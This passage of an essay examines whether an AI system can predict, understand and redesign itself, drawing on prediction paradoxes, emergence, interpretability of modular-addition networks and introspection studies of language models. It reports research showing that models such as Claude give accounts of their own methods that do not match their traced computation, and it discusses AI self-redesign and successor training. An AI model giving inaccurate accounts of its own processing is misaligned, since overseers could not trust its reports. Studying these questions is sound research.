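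As Fink reconstructs the idea, a machine that predicts its own behaviour must allow for the effects of its prediction. The revised prediction has effects too, so the revisions never end. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) identifies further arguments in the work of Popper, who suggested that a machine cannot describe its own activity of describing and cannot contain enough information about itself. The quine, a program that prints its own source code, weakens the claim about describing. Popper also argued that a machine cannot tell in advance whether it will later be able to answer a question of the kind that Gödel's theorem makes unanswerable for it. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could respond to every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict. They add that Popper himself seems to have thought his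 arguments fell short of a full proof.

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay made a related argument about free choice. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagines a scientist with perfect knowledge of someone's brain who writes a description of it and shows it to them. If the description concerns their breathing, reading it may excite them and change the rate, but the scientist can allow for this by writing down the rate they will have after reading. MacKay thought the scientist could not make the same allowance when describing the part of the brain that takes in the description, because the brain would already have to be in the state that reading was going to produce. The person would be wrong to believe that description, however accurate it was before they saw it. MacKay called a choice "logically indeterminate" for the person making it.

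MacKay was right that showing someone a description of their own brain can make it false, but it doesn't follow that every such description must be false. The sentence "This sentence contains five words" is true, even though the word "five" is itself one of the five words. With "four" instead, it would be false, so the writer has to find a number that is correct once it is written in. Fink makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that a prediction can account for its own effects and remain true after someone reads it. Whether a description that stays true exists for a given brain depends on how that brain reacts, which MacKay's argument doesn't settle.

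Some systems react in a way that leaves no fitting prediction. Rummens and Cuypers ask what happens when one system must write down 0 or 1 as its prediction of another system's choice, and the other reads the prediction and always does the opposite. If P is the prediction, a correct one would have to satisfy

P = not-P

which is impossible. More knowledge or computing power makes no difference. Suppose the predictor has a rule to write 0 whenever it can find no correct answer. Then it will write 0 and the other system will choose 1. Everyone can work this out beforehand, including the predictor, but the predictor still cannot write 1 without making that wrong too. It knows what will happen and has no way of announcing it correctly.

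A few lines of code can produce this contrariness, so it requires neither free will nor intelligence. A system that can calculate what the predictor will write can defy the prediction without reading it. Everything in the example is determined, and Rummens and Cuypers point out that an observer outside the universe could predict both the written 0 and the choice of 1, because nobody inside could react to that prediction. This counts against Takács's view that the paradox shows determinism contradicts itself.

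People on Earth can come close to that position when predicting something barely affects it. Calculating Jupiter's orbit, for example, has no noticeable effect on Jupiter. The effect is harder to avoid when a system predicts itself, but an AI system can reduce it by running a copy of itself in a sealed environment and saving the result to a file it does not open. The saved prediction may be correct, but once the system reads the file, its input has changed and the prediction may no longer hold.

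### Self-consistent predictions

Economists met the same problem with public forecasts. A published poll may change the election result it predicts by drawing voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public prediction can still exist if people's reactions vary smoothly with the forecast.

Suppose someone tells a man the probability p that he will go running tomorrow, and hearing a higher number encourages him. His actual chance of going is then

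0.2 + 0.5p

If the forecast is 0, his chance is 0.2 and the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 0.4 gives a chance of 0.2 + 0.2, which is 0.4, so it stays correct after he hears it. The forecaster can find this number by the repeated revision that Popper treats as hopeless. Starting from 0, each revision takes account of the forecast before it, giving 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375. The error halves each time, so the forecasts approach 0.4 without ever quite reaching it.

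If the man's chance changes without jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast must equal the chance that results from it. A forecast of 0 is either correct or too low, and a forecast of 1 is either correct or too high. If neither is correct, raising the forecast from 0 to 1 takes it from too low to too high, so it must equal the man's chance somewhere in between.

Suppose a strict contrarian always runs when the forecast probability p that he will run is below one half, and never runs otherwise. His chance of running jumps from 1 to 0 when p reaches one half, so no forecast is correct. A milder contrarian, whose chance of running is 1 − p, has a consistent forecast of 0.5. A forecaster who started from 0 and repeatedly revised the forecast to match the resulting chance would not find it, because the forecasts would alternate between 1 and 0. The forecaster would have to solve p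 = 1 − p directly.

Svozil sets out the general form of these impossibility arguments, which rely on an operation that changes every value it receives. The halting proof, Lloyd's table and the contrary choice all use such an operation, turning yes into no. The runner's formula leaves 0.4 unchanged, so it gives no such proof. Rummens and Cuypers regard reactions that allow a correct announcement as exceptional, but their own example suggests otherwise. A system that hears a prediction of 0 or 1 and responds with 0 or 1 can react in only four ways. It can always choose 0, always choose 1, obey the prediction or defy it, and only defiance rules out a correct prediction.

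However, a self-consistent forecast of 0.4 leaves open whether the man will run tomorrow. In other cases, more than one forecast is self-consistent. If depositors believe a prediction that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail, while a prediction that it will survive may keep it open. Either prediction would then be correct, and whoever chooses between them is partly deciding whether the bank fails. Similarly, if a system always did what it predicted, its predictions would never be wrong, but they would really be decisions.

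### Predicting the effects of a redesign

A system that plans to rewrite itself needs to know what the new version will do. The feedback problem is fairly easy to avoid in this case, because the new version is a separate program that the system can test without showing it any forecast. The remaining limits are mostly ones that human engineers also face, since no general method can predict every consequence of every possible change.

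Particular changes are much easier to check. The system can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 inputs and compare the results. If the inputs are a random sample of those the new version will receive in use, and it makes no serious mistakes on them, its true rate of serious mistakes is probably below about 3 in 10,000. The test is much weaker evidence about kinds of input that the sample left out.

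Some consequences can also be limited without being predicted. A time limit stops a program, whatever it is doing. If a neural network controls a motor, a few lines of ordinary code can cap the motor's speed, and the cap will hold for any network that cannot alter those lines. Long chains of redesign are harder, because a test of the next version does not cover the versions that it later writes. Each of those would need its own tests or limits.

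## What emergence does to understanding and editing a network

Testing can show whether a change has worked, but a system also has to choose which changes to try. According to a common argument, knowing its own parts would not help it choose, because intelligence arises from interactions among a huge number of simple units. No single unit contains any of it, just as a French speaker's knowledge of French is not in any single neuron. So a system could know every one of its units and connections and still be unable to explain what the whole does. Without that explanation, it would not know which of several billion connections to alter.

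A property of a whole is emergent if no part has it alone and it arises from how the parts interact. Intelligence is almost certainly emergent in this sense, but that is not enough to support the rest of the argument.

### Weak and strong emergence

A property is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from complete knowledge of the parts, their arrangement and the laws they obey. Some philosophers think consciousness is strongly emergent. A weakly emergent property follows from the parts, but only through a great many interactions. Under the philosopher Mark Bedau's stricter 1997 definition, a property is weakly emergent if the only way to derive it from the parts and their rules is to simulate the system.

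People who make the argument often cite the physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied that scientists could work out the rest of science from them, because "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear" (quoted in Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, 2025). He thought each level needed its own research, but he did not say that such research must fail.

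Strong emergence doesn't support the argument when the system is a neural network. An exact copy of the network behaves the same way, so whatever the network does follows from its parts. Weak emergence fits better, but it allows for shortcuts that nobody would guess from the rules.

The Game of Life, which Bedau discussed, has both kinds of case. It is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Five live cells in one arrangement form a "glider", which reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. No cell moves and the rules don't describe movement, but anyone who has noticed gliders can predict that after 4,000 steps on an otherwise empty grid, the glider will be 1,000 cells away diagonally. Another arrangement of five live cells, the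 R-pentomino, changes in an apparently disordered way for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and people found this out by running it.

The R-pentomino seems to be computationally irreducible in Wolfram's sense, meaning that there is no shortcut to predicting its outcome. If a trained network were like this at every level of detail, its owner could run it but never summarize it. However, a process can be irreducible in full detail and still have a simple large-scale pattern. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied grids of cells similar to the Game of Life, grouped the cells into blocks, and found that in some irreducible systems the blocks followed a simpler, predictable rule. The argument from emergence therefore needs the further premise that a trained network has no short description at any level that could guide a change.

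### The case that no short description exists

The neuroscientists Lillicrap and Kording come close to defending that premise in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Fewer than 100 lines of code are enough to write a network that learns to recognize objects, and students can understand every line. But once training has set the network's millions of weights, even its makers cannot explain how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights.

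Lillicrap and Kording think the reason may be that some skills cannot be compressed. There are 255,168 games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games, and centuries of instruction books have not reduced good play to a short list of rules. However many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still matter a good deal. Everyday knowledge may be even harder to compress. Adults know that balloons can be rubber or foil and that clowns carry them, and none of this follows from a general principle. People recognize roughly 30,000 categories of object and know a lot about each.

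The paper also questions whether a gas, the standard example of a system with a compact explanation, is a good comparison for a brain. Gas atoms of one kind are interchangeable and soon lose any record of their past. Each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth, so averaging over cells could throw away what matters.

Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, concludes that networks can be described more compactly than their size suggests. She cites networks that work as well with a fraction of their weights, and a study in which researchers could predict up to 95 per cent of a network's weights from the other 5 per cent. But a more compact description may be no easier to understand. Lillicrap and Kording report that engineers could not easily shrink photo-recognition networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers,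 and that people could not make sense of the small versions either.

The argument is more convincing about the facts a network stores than about how the network works. A telephone directory contains a million facts that nobody can compress much, but a child can understand how to look up a number, and an engineer can speed up the search without learning any of the entries. A system might similarly improve its own reasoning or memory without understanding most of what it has stored. But a neural network may use the same weights to store facts and to process them, so it may not be possible to separate the two.

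### Emergence as an aid to understanding

Emergence can also make a system easier to understand. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that in science the term has always implied this. When a property emerges, the system has reorganized in a way that allows a compact explanation, which they call a coarse-grained description. The new description "screens off" the details, which means that someone who has it gains nothing by knowing them. If m is the full state of the system and M is the coarse-grained one, this amounts to

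P(next M | M, m) = P(next M | M)

so that adding m leaves the prediction unchanged. Engineers build bridges without quantum mechanics because the strength and weight of steel screen off what its electrons are doing. Without emergence, the only way to make sense of anything would be through its smallest parts.

On this definition, the sceptical argument is backwards, because an emergent ability would be one that somebody can explain without going through the weights. But the definition makes emergence harder to establish. AI researchers commonly call an ability emergent if large models have it and smaller ones do not. Krakauer and colleagues reply that good performance, however sudden, doesn't show that a model has a simple mechanism inside.

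They are especially cautious about trained systems. Quartz produces a voltage when squeezed because many identical units follow simple laws, without anyone having aimed for that result. They call this "knowledge-out" emergence. Brains and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which absorb their structure from a complicated environment, with each component adjusted individually. Such a system can still have a coarse-grained description, but in the extreme case, much as Lillicrap and Kording fear, it might just reproduce every detail of its surroundings and contain no simpler model. One of their borderline cases is OthelloGPT, a network that learned the board game Othello only from lists of legal moves. It seems to have formed an internal picture of the board, but another study described that picture as a large "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

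Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A system has an emergent capability if a compact internal mechanism lets it do some task. It has emergent intelligence if it can use such compact ideas across many different problems with small changes. For example, physicists use the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. A pocket calculator has many efficient methods but cannot turn one into another, as a good mathematician can. They thought language models showed emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence in them was unproven.

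More recent work has supplied some of the evidence they asked for. Berti and colleagues apply the same standard in a revised version of their survey that covers work from 2026. For each ability, they ask whether anyone has found a simple internal mechanism and whether changing it changes the behaviour. They report such evidence for a handful of abilities, including the ability to continue abstract patterns. The mechanism for this replaces words with symbols, continues the pattern in symbols and then retrieves the matching word. This is at least the sort of mechanism that reasoning by analogy would require. But researchers had not tested most of the 137 abilities in a well-known 2022 list by Jason Wei and colleagues.

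In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) objects that the standard would disqualify most human thinking. In a 1980 experiment, some people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They were then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. Only 3 of the 15 who weren't told the story was relevant found the answer, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Expert knowledge is often narrow too. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random, and expert bridge players adapt less well than novices to arbitrary rule changes. Kilov concludes that general intelligence could be an "archipelago" of separate skills with no unifying principles.

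Kilov claims only that a system could be generally intelligent without emergent intelligence, and doesn't claim that language models have it. His evidence also partly supports Krakauer and colleagues, who have in mind ideas that a few words can transfer. When experimenters told people to use the general's story as a hint, everyone in one version of the experiment solved the problem. If Kilov is right, there may be no short theory of a whole mind, but a system could still understand and improve its skills one at a time if they are as separate as he suggests.

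### A network that adds on a circle

Researchers have recovered an emergent algorithm in detail from at least one kind of small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with a little over 200,000 weights to add whole numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions numbered 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 goes once round the clock and ends at 37. There are only 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them.

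The network soon answered every training question correctly but failed on questions outside the training data. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those other questions rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". Nobody had programmed in the rules of addition or the fact that the numbers go round in a circle.

The network turned each number into an angle. It did this at five different speeds, or frequencies, so that one step along the number line turned the dial by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions out of 113. If k is one of these five numbers and w = 2πk/113, the network represented an input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. On the paper's account, it then combined them using a formula from school trigonometry,

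cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gave every possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Combining the network's five frequencies makes the right answer stand out. With k = 1 alone, the right answer to 100 + 50 (37) would score 1 and its neighbour 38 would score 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

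Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its error much larger, and removing everything except the five reduced its error by 70 per cent. A few lines of trigonometry are therefore enough to predict the network's output with almost none of the detail in the weights, although no single neuron does the addition.

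They also found that the sudden improvement had a gradual cause. The trigonometric mechanism formed between roughly passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the network still failed on new questions. The improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorized answers. But they measured this progress using the five frequencies found in the finished network, and they could not predict when the improvement would come.

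Later researchers still described the network as representing numbers as points on a circle, but revised the account of how it adds them. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks use what they called the "pizza" method, rather than the "clock" method of adding angles directly. The pizza method takes the midpoint between two points on the circle and doubles its angle. For points at 20 and 60 degrees, the midpoint is at 40 degrees, and doubling this gives 80, the correct sum. The method fails when the points are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction, so the network has to rely on other frequencies.

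In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues noted that earlier work had described the inputs and outputs of the network's main layer of neurons, but not how the layer computes one from the other. In pizza networks that added modulo 59, they found that each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the sum of these areas approximates the score for each answer. They judge an explanation by how much work it saves in checking what the layer does, compared with running the layer on every possible input.

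*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) then argued that all these networks share one strategy, a loose version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that you can identify any whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of likely candidates, and only the right answer scores well on every frequency. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the two methods. It found that both kinds had the internal geometry of the pizza method, and concluded that the clock method does not arise naturally in practice.

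If this is correct, the 2023 account was right about the circle and the frequencies but probably wrong about how the network combines the two numbers, even though it had passed several tests. An engineer using it to remove a frequency would have got the expected result, but one using it to redesign the neurons might not have.

Researchers were still studying this small problem in 2026. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust finding across many studies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) claims to fully explain how two-layer networks learn the task. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) argues that earlier work had not fully explained why training finds this solution.

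The case shows that people can explain at least one emergent ability in a trained network, but it is weak evidence about large models. Modular addition has an exact, compact solution that people already knew, so the researchers could recognize it in the network. Nothing similar exists for writing a good letter or knowing about balloons. The researchers could also check every possible input, which is hopeless for a language model. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks. Automated tools have since reduced the manual work. But Krakauer and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic's researchers that, even in fairly simple contexts, a faithful description of what a language model does would require an overwhelmingly large causal diagram.

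### Modules, evolution and design

A complex system is easier to understand and change if its parts are fairly separate. In 1962 Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. He imagined a building with well-insulated outer walls, less well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. After a short time, you can predict how the building will warm or cool from just one temperature per room. Near-decomposability is therefore one way a system can have a coarse-grained description.

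Dividing a network into groups can greatly reduce the number of interactions to consider. If 1,000 units all affect one another, there are 499,500 pairs. If the units form 20 groups of 50 and the groups affect one another only as wholes, there are 24,500 pairs within groups and 190 between them, about a twentieth as many. An engineer can also change one group and predict fairly well where the effects will stop.

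Simon thought that evolution would favour such systems. He compared two watchmakers who are often interrupted while building watches of 1,000 parts each. One starts again whenever he puts down an unfinished watch. The other builds stable pieces of ten parts and then joins them, so he loses only the piece he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, the first finishes about one watch in 23,000 attempts, while the second finishes nine in ten of his small pieces.

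Yet many people regard the brain as opaque because evolution built it. Evolution keeps whatever works, including makeshift solutions and connections that no designer would have chosen, whether or not the result is readable. On this view, it matters little that the brain people are trying to understand is their own, since a rabbit's brain baffles them in a similar way. A mind that engineers had designed to be legible might have labelled modules, documentation and limits on how one part can affect another. Some modules could still be trained networks that nobody understands, provided the rest of the system relied only on their measured error rates. Such a mind could double its memory, or move to faster hardware that met the same specifications, without a theory of its own intelligence.

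This view and Simon's are compatible, because a body can have separate organs even if the tissue inside each one is tangled. The view also gives a good reason not to generalize from brains to all possible minds. But it doesn't show that today's AI systems are easier to understand than brains, because ordinary training rewards correct output whether or not anyone can follow how the network produced it.

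Training sometimes produces modules that nobody designed. In the modular-addition network, 433 of the 512 neurons each worked mostly at a single frequency, and the network simply added the contributions of the five frequencies at the end. Separation can also improve performance. Lindsay describes a study in which networks that recognized both speech and music could share three layers of processing, but then needed separate branches to do both tasks well.

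Inspecting a network's parts may not show how important each one is. Lindsay reports that in image-recognition networks, how selectively a unit responds is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls when researchers remove it. A system that labelled each of its own units by what it responds to could therefore still change the wrong one. Nobody knows how much ability a system would have to give up to be fully legible, but Lillicrap and Kording note that simplified systems tend to perform poorly in complex domains.

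### Changing the training recipe

If a network turns out to have no compact description, its owner can still understand and change how it was made. Lillicrap and Kording recommend this approach, arguing that knowing a network's architecture, its learning rule and the error it was trained to reduce is far more useful for altering it than having the finished weights. Engineers already improve networks largely by revising those three things. Even for the human brain, the inherited instructions are limited by DNA to about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of that is redundant or unrelated to the brain. A system that could never understand its own weights could use the same method to train a better successor. Lillicrap and Kording also leave open the possibility that a more capable AI could understand trained networks that people cannot.

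One number in the training recipe, the strength of weight decay, helped determine whether the modular-addition network learned to add or just memorized answers. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Memorizing the answers takes larger weights than the trigonometric method, so weight decay gradually favours the trigonometric method. When Nanda and colleagues reduced weight decay, the network took much longer to generalize, and without weight decay or something similar it never did. An engineer could discover this effect of weight decay by experiment without knowing anything about the circle.

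A recipe also includes the training data, which Lindsay calls an undeniably non-compact part of the method. Nobody can keep in mind all the text a language model learns from, but people can still add text where a model is weak.

Knowing how a model is built and trained is not enough to predict what it will be able to do. As Berti and colleagues recount, a language model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Part of such a jump may come from the scoring. If a model must get all four digits of an answer right, and its chance of getting each digit right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 6 to 24 to 66 per cent. Giving credit for each correct digit makes the improvement look smoother, but it is a poor way to judge arithmetic, because an answer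 of 2,724 gets most of the credit when the right answer is 9,724. Some jumps also remain under smoother measures.

Chance also affects whether a network acquires an ability. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained between 200 and 250 small transformers at each of several sizes, changing only the random starting point within each size. Near the size at which an ability appeared, some networks learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose smoothly with size. Someone who knew the training recipe perfectly could have estimated the odds of success from earlier runs, but would still have had to test each network to find out whether it had learned the task.

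## What people and language models can report about their own processing

Researchers learned how the modular-addition network works by measuring its internals. A system could skip much of that work if it could notice and report what it was doing. People seem to do this all the time. Someone who has just chosen a coat can usually explain the choice quickly and confidently.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people's explanations of their own behavior often don't come from looking inward. In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied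 that it had made a difference when asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their behaviour with theories they share with everyone around them, such as the theory that good stockings have a fine knit. They pointed to experiments in which outsiders who had only heard about the situation guessed much the same reasons the participants gave. If the participants had been observing their own decisions, they should have given more accurate reasons than the outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know things about themselves that others cannot see, such as what they are attending to or planning, and limited their claim to the processes that lead to a judgement.

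Later work narrowed the claim. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report much more reliably when they think aloud during a task than when they explain it afterwards. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head can report each intermediate result because it passes through their attention. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stockings experiment itself. If a shopper looked from left to right and kept the latest pair unless an earlier one seemed better, position affected the choice only by setting the order in which the pairs were compared. A shopper who said the last pair had seemed best might have been describing the decision correctly.

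The way people are questioned also affects what they can report. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain the choice. Most people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2013, an interviewer first helped some participants carefully describe how they had chosen. These participants noticed the swap about 80 per cent of the time.

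### What a test has to rule out

A language model's account of itself deserves even more suspicion. Its training text contains many descriptions of people introspecting, so it can write a plausible account without using any information about its own processing. A model that describes itself as a transformer is usually right, but it would probably produce the same description if its engineers had secretly built something else.

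The transformer architecture allows for introspection. As the network produces each new word, its attention mechanism can use values it computed for earlier words, as well as the words themselves. The model's answer to a question about what it was doing a moment ago could therefore draw on a partial record of its earlier computation. An experiment is needed to determine whether the answer uses that record or is just a guess.

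In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective. It must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. This dependence must run inside the network, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must register the state as its own. A report could fail this last condition if someone stimulates a network so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because the stimulation made that word the most likely. Lindsey says his experiments give only indirect evidence on this condition.

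Cues that any observer could use are a common source of false positives in tests of introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) describes a dispute about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan had reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Siyuan Song and colleagues then found that the model's answers followed the style of the sentence. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, and when asked for a "factual" one, a low temperature. A different model that saw only the text judged the temperature just as well.

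*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found the same weakness in a more technical test. Li Ji-An and colleagues had given a model sentences with labels calculated from its activations, then asked it to label new sentences. It did well, which seemed to show that it could access those activations. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the input words before the network processes them, and these classifiers matched or beat the model. In another version of the task, the labels depended on whether a sentence described something immoral. When Singh and colleagues replaced these labels with ones that had no such meaning, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label.

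They got a similar result when testing whether models know how strongly they hold a belief. The model saw false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and had to estimate the strength of its stored answer and of the false one. Llama-3-70B was right 46 per cent of the time about the stored answer and 54 per cent about the false one. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" scored 50 and 55 per cent. The models may still have used their internal states in these tests, but the scores are not evidence that they did. The failure with meaningless labels is only weak evidence against introspection, since a system might notice states that matter to its work and miss an arbitrary combination of activations.

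Singh and colleagues also require what they call second-order computation, in which the network represents something about its own representations. Every task a network performs uses its internal state. For example, a network uses its activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but nobody would call that introspection. Even a simple alarm that printed "my activations were altered" whenever they grew too large would be accurate and depend on the internal state.

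This condition matters for deciding whether a machine has introspection in the philosophical sense, but it matters less for redesign. A fuel gauge is useful to a driver even though it doesn't represent itself as a gauge. Similarly, a system looking for its own faults could make good use of accurate readings of its internal state, however it obtained them.

### How Claude adds and how it says it adds

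*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares one model's account of its method with a partial trace of what it did. The trace shows two paths running in parallel when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, answers "36 + 59". One path estimates the sum at around 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The model answers 95, which is the number ending in 5 nearest to 92.

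When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but it had to find its own way to add during training. The shoppers who talked about the quality of the stockings seem to have done something similar. The question to Claude is ambiguous, though, and a person who had answered from memory might also reply with a method that justifies the answer.

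The comparison is reliable only if the trace is accurate. Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore train a substitute for part of the network. It has many more units, called features, but only a few are active at once. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as numbers ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, discard the minor contributions, and draw the rest as a diagram called an attribution graph. The graph is a hypothesis, which they test by suppressing or strengthening a feature in the original model and checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the graph.

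Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graph captures only part of the computation. It is also built by taking as given which earlier words the attention mechanism draws on, so it doesn't explain why the mechanism draws on them.

Models may not all add in the same way. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that they add by a version of the "clock" method. This may be compatible with the two paths in Claude, since height on a helix can track the size of a number while the angle tracks its last digit. Explanations of the modular-addition network were later revised, which is a reason to expect revisions to both of these accounts, but neither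 includes carrying the 1.

### Self-prediction and self-explanation

A model might know what it will do without knowing how it does it. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether models can predict their own answers. A typical question gave a prompt and asked for the second letter of the reply the model would give. The researchers trained Llama 70B on such questions about its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same facts about Llama. On new questions, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly a little under half the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly roughly a third of the time. Llama's advantage did not extend to harder tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

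GPT-4o had the same evidence about Llama's behaviour, so Llama was probably using something GPT-4o lacked. Singh and colleagues point out that Llama could have done this by partly working out the reply internally and then reading off the second letter. This would be privileged access, but it would give Llama no more insight into its workings than an engineer gets from running a copy of the model.

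In another 2025 paper, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such advantage. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, and it usually gives "The keys are here" a higher probability than "The keys is here". The researchers asked 21 open models questions about grammar and about likely next words, and compared the answers with the probabilities each model assigned. If a model used its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model, but the researchers found no such difference.

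The two results differ partly because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues tested models without such training. Binder's group also compared models with different habits, such as GPT-4o and Llama, whereas Song's comparisons included near-twins that share almost all their habits. Song and another group of colleagues have argued that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself. Lindsey thinks a model has privileged access to the concepts it has learned, but that this need not involve any awareness of its own processing.

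Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations help others predict them. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other models then tried to predict its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age, both with and without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

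(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the explanation has raised accuracy by 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, this share ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

Any sensible explanation might help a little, so the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The GPT-5 models, for example, scored 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models'. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could also supply.

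Some of the remaining advantage may come from notes that reasoning models write before answering. However, the Gemma 3 models, which write no such notes, had an advantage of 1.7 points. A model's explanations may also reflect how it usually judges such cases, whether or not it examined this particular decision. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men.

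### Injected thoughts

When a model reports an ordinary thought, nobody knows what the right answer is. Lindsey got round this by planting the thought. To find a pattern for "dust", he recorded a model's activations as it was about to answer "Tell me about dust", and subtracted the average of its activations for other words. If v is the resulting pattern and h is the running state at some layer, the injection changes h to

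h + αv

where α sets the strength. The prompt explained that an experimenter might inject thoughts, then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to say that it did, name the right concept, and report the injection before writing the word itself. Otherwise it could have worked out the answer by reading its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 per cent. The same injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, which suggests they were not just making it agreeable.

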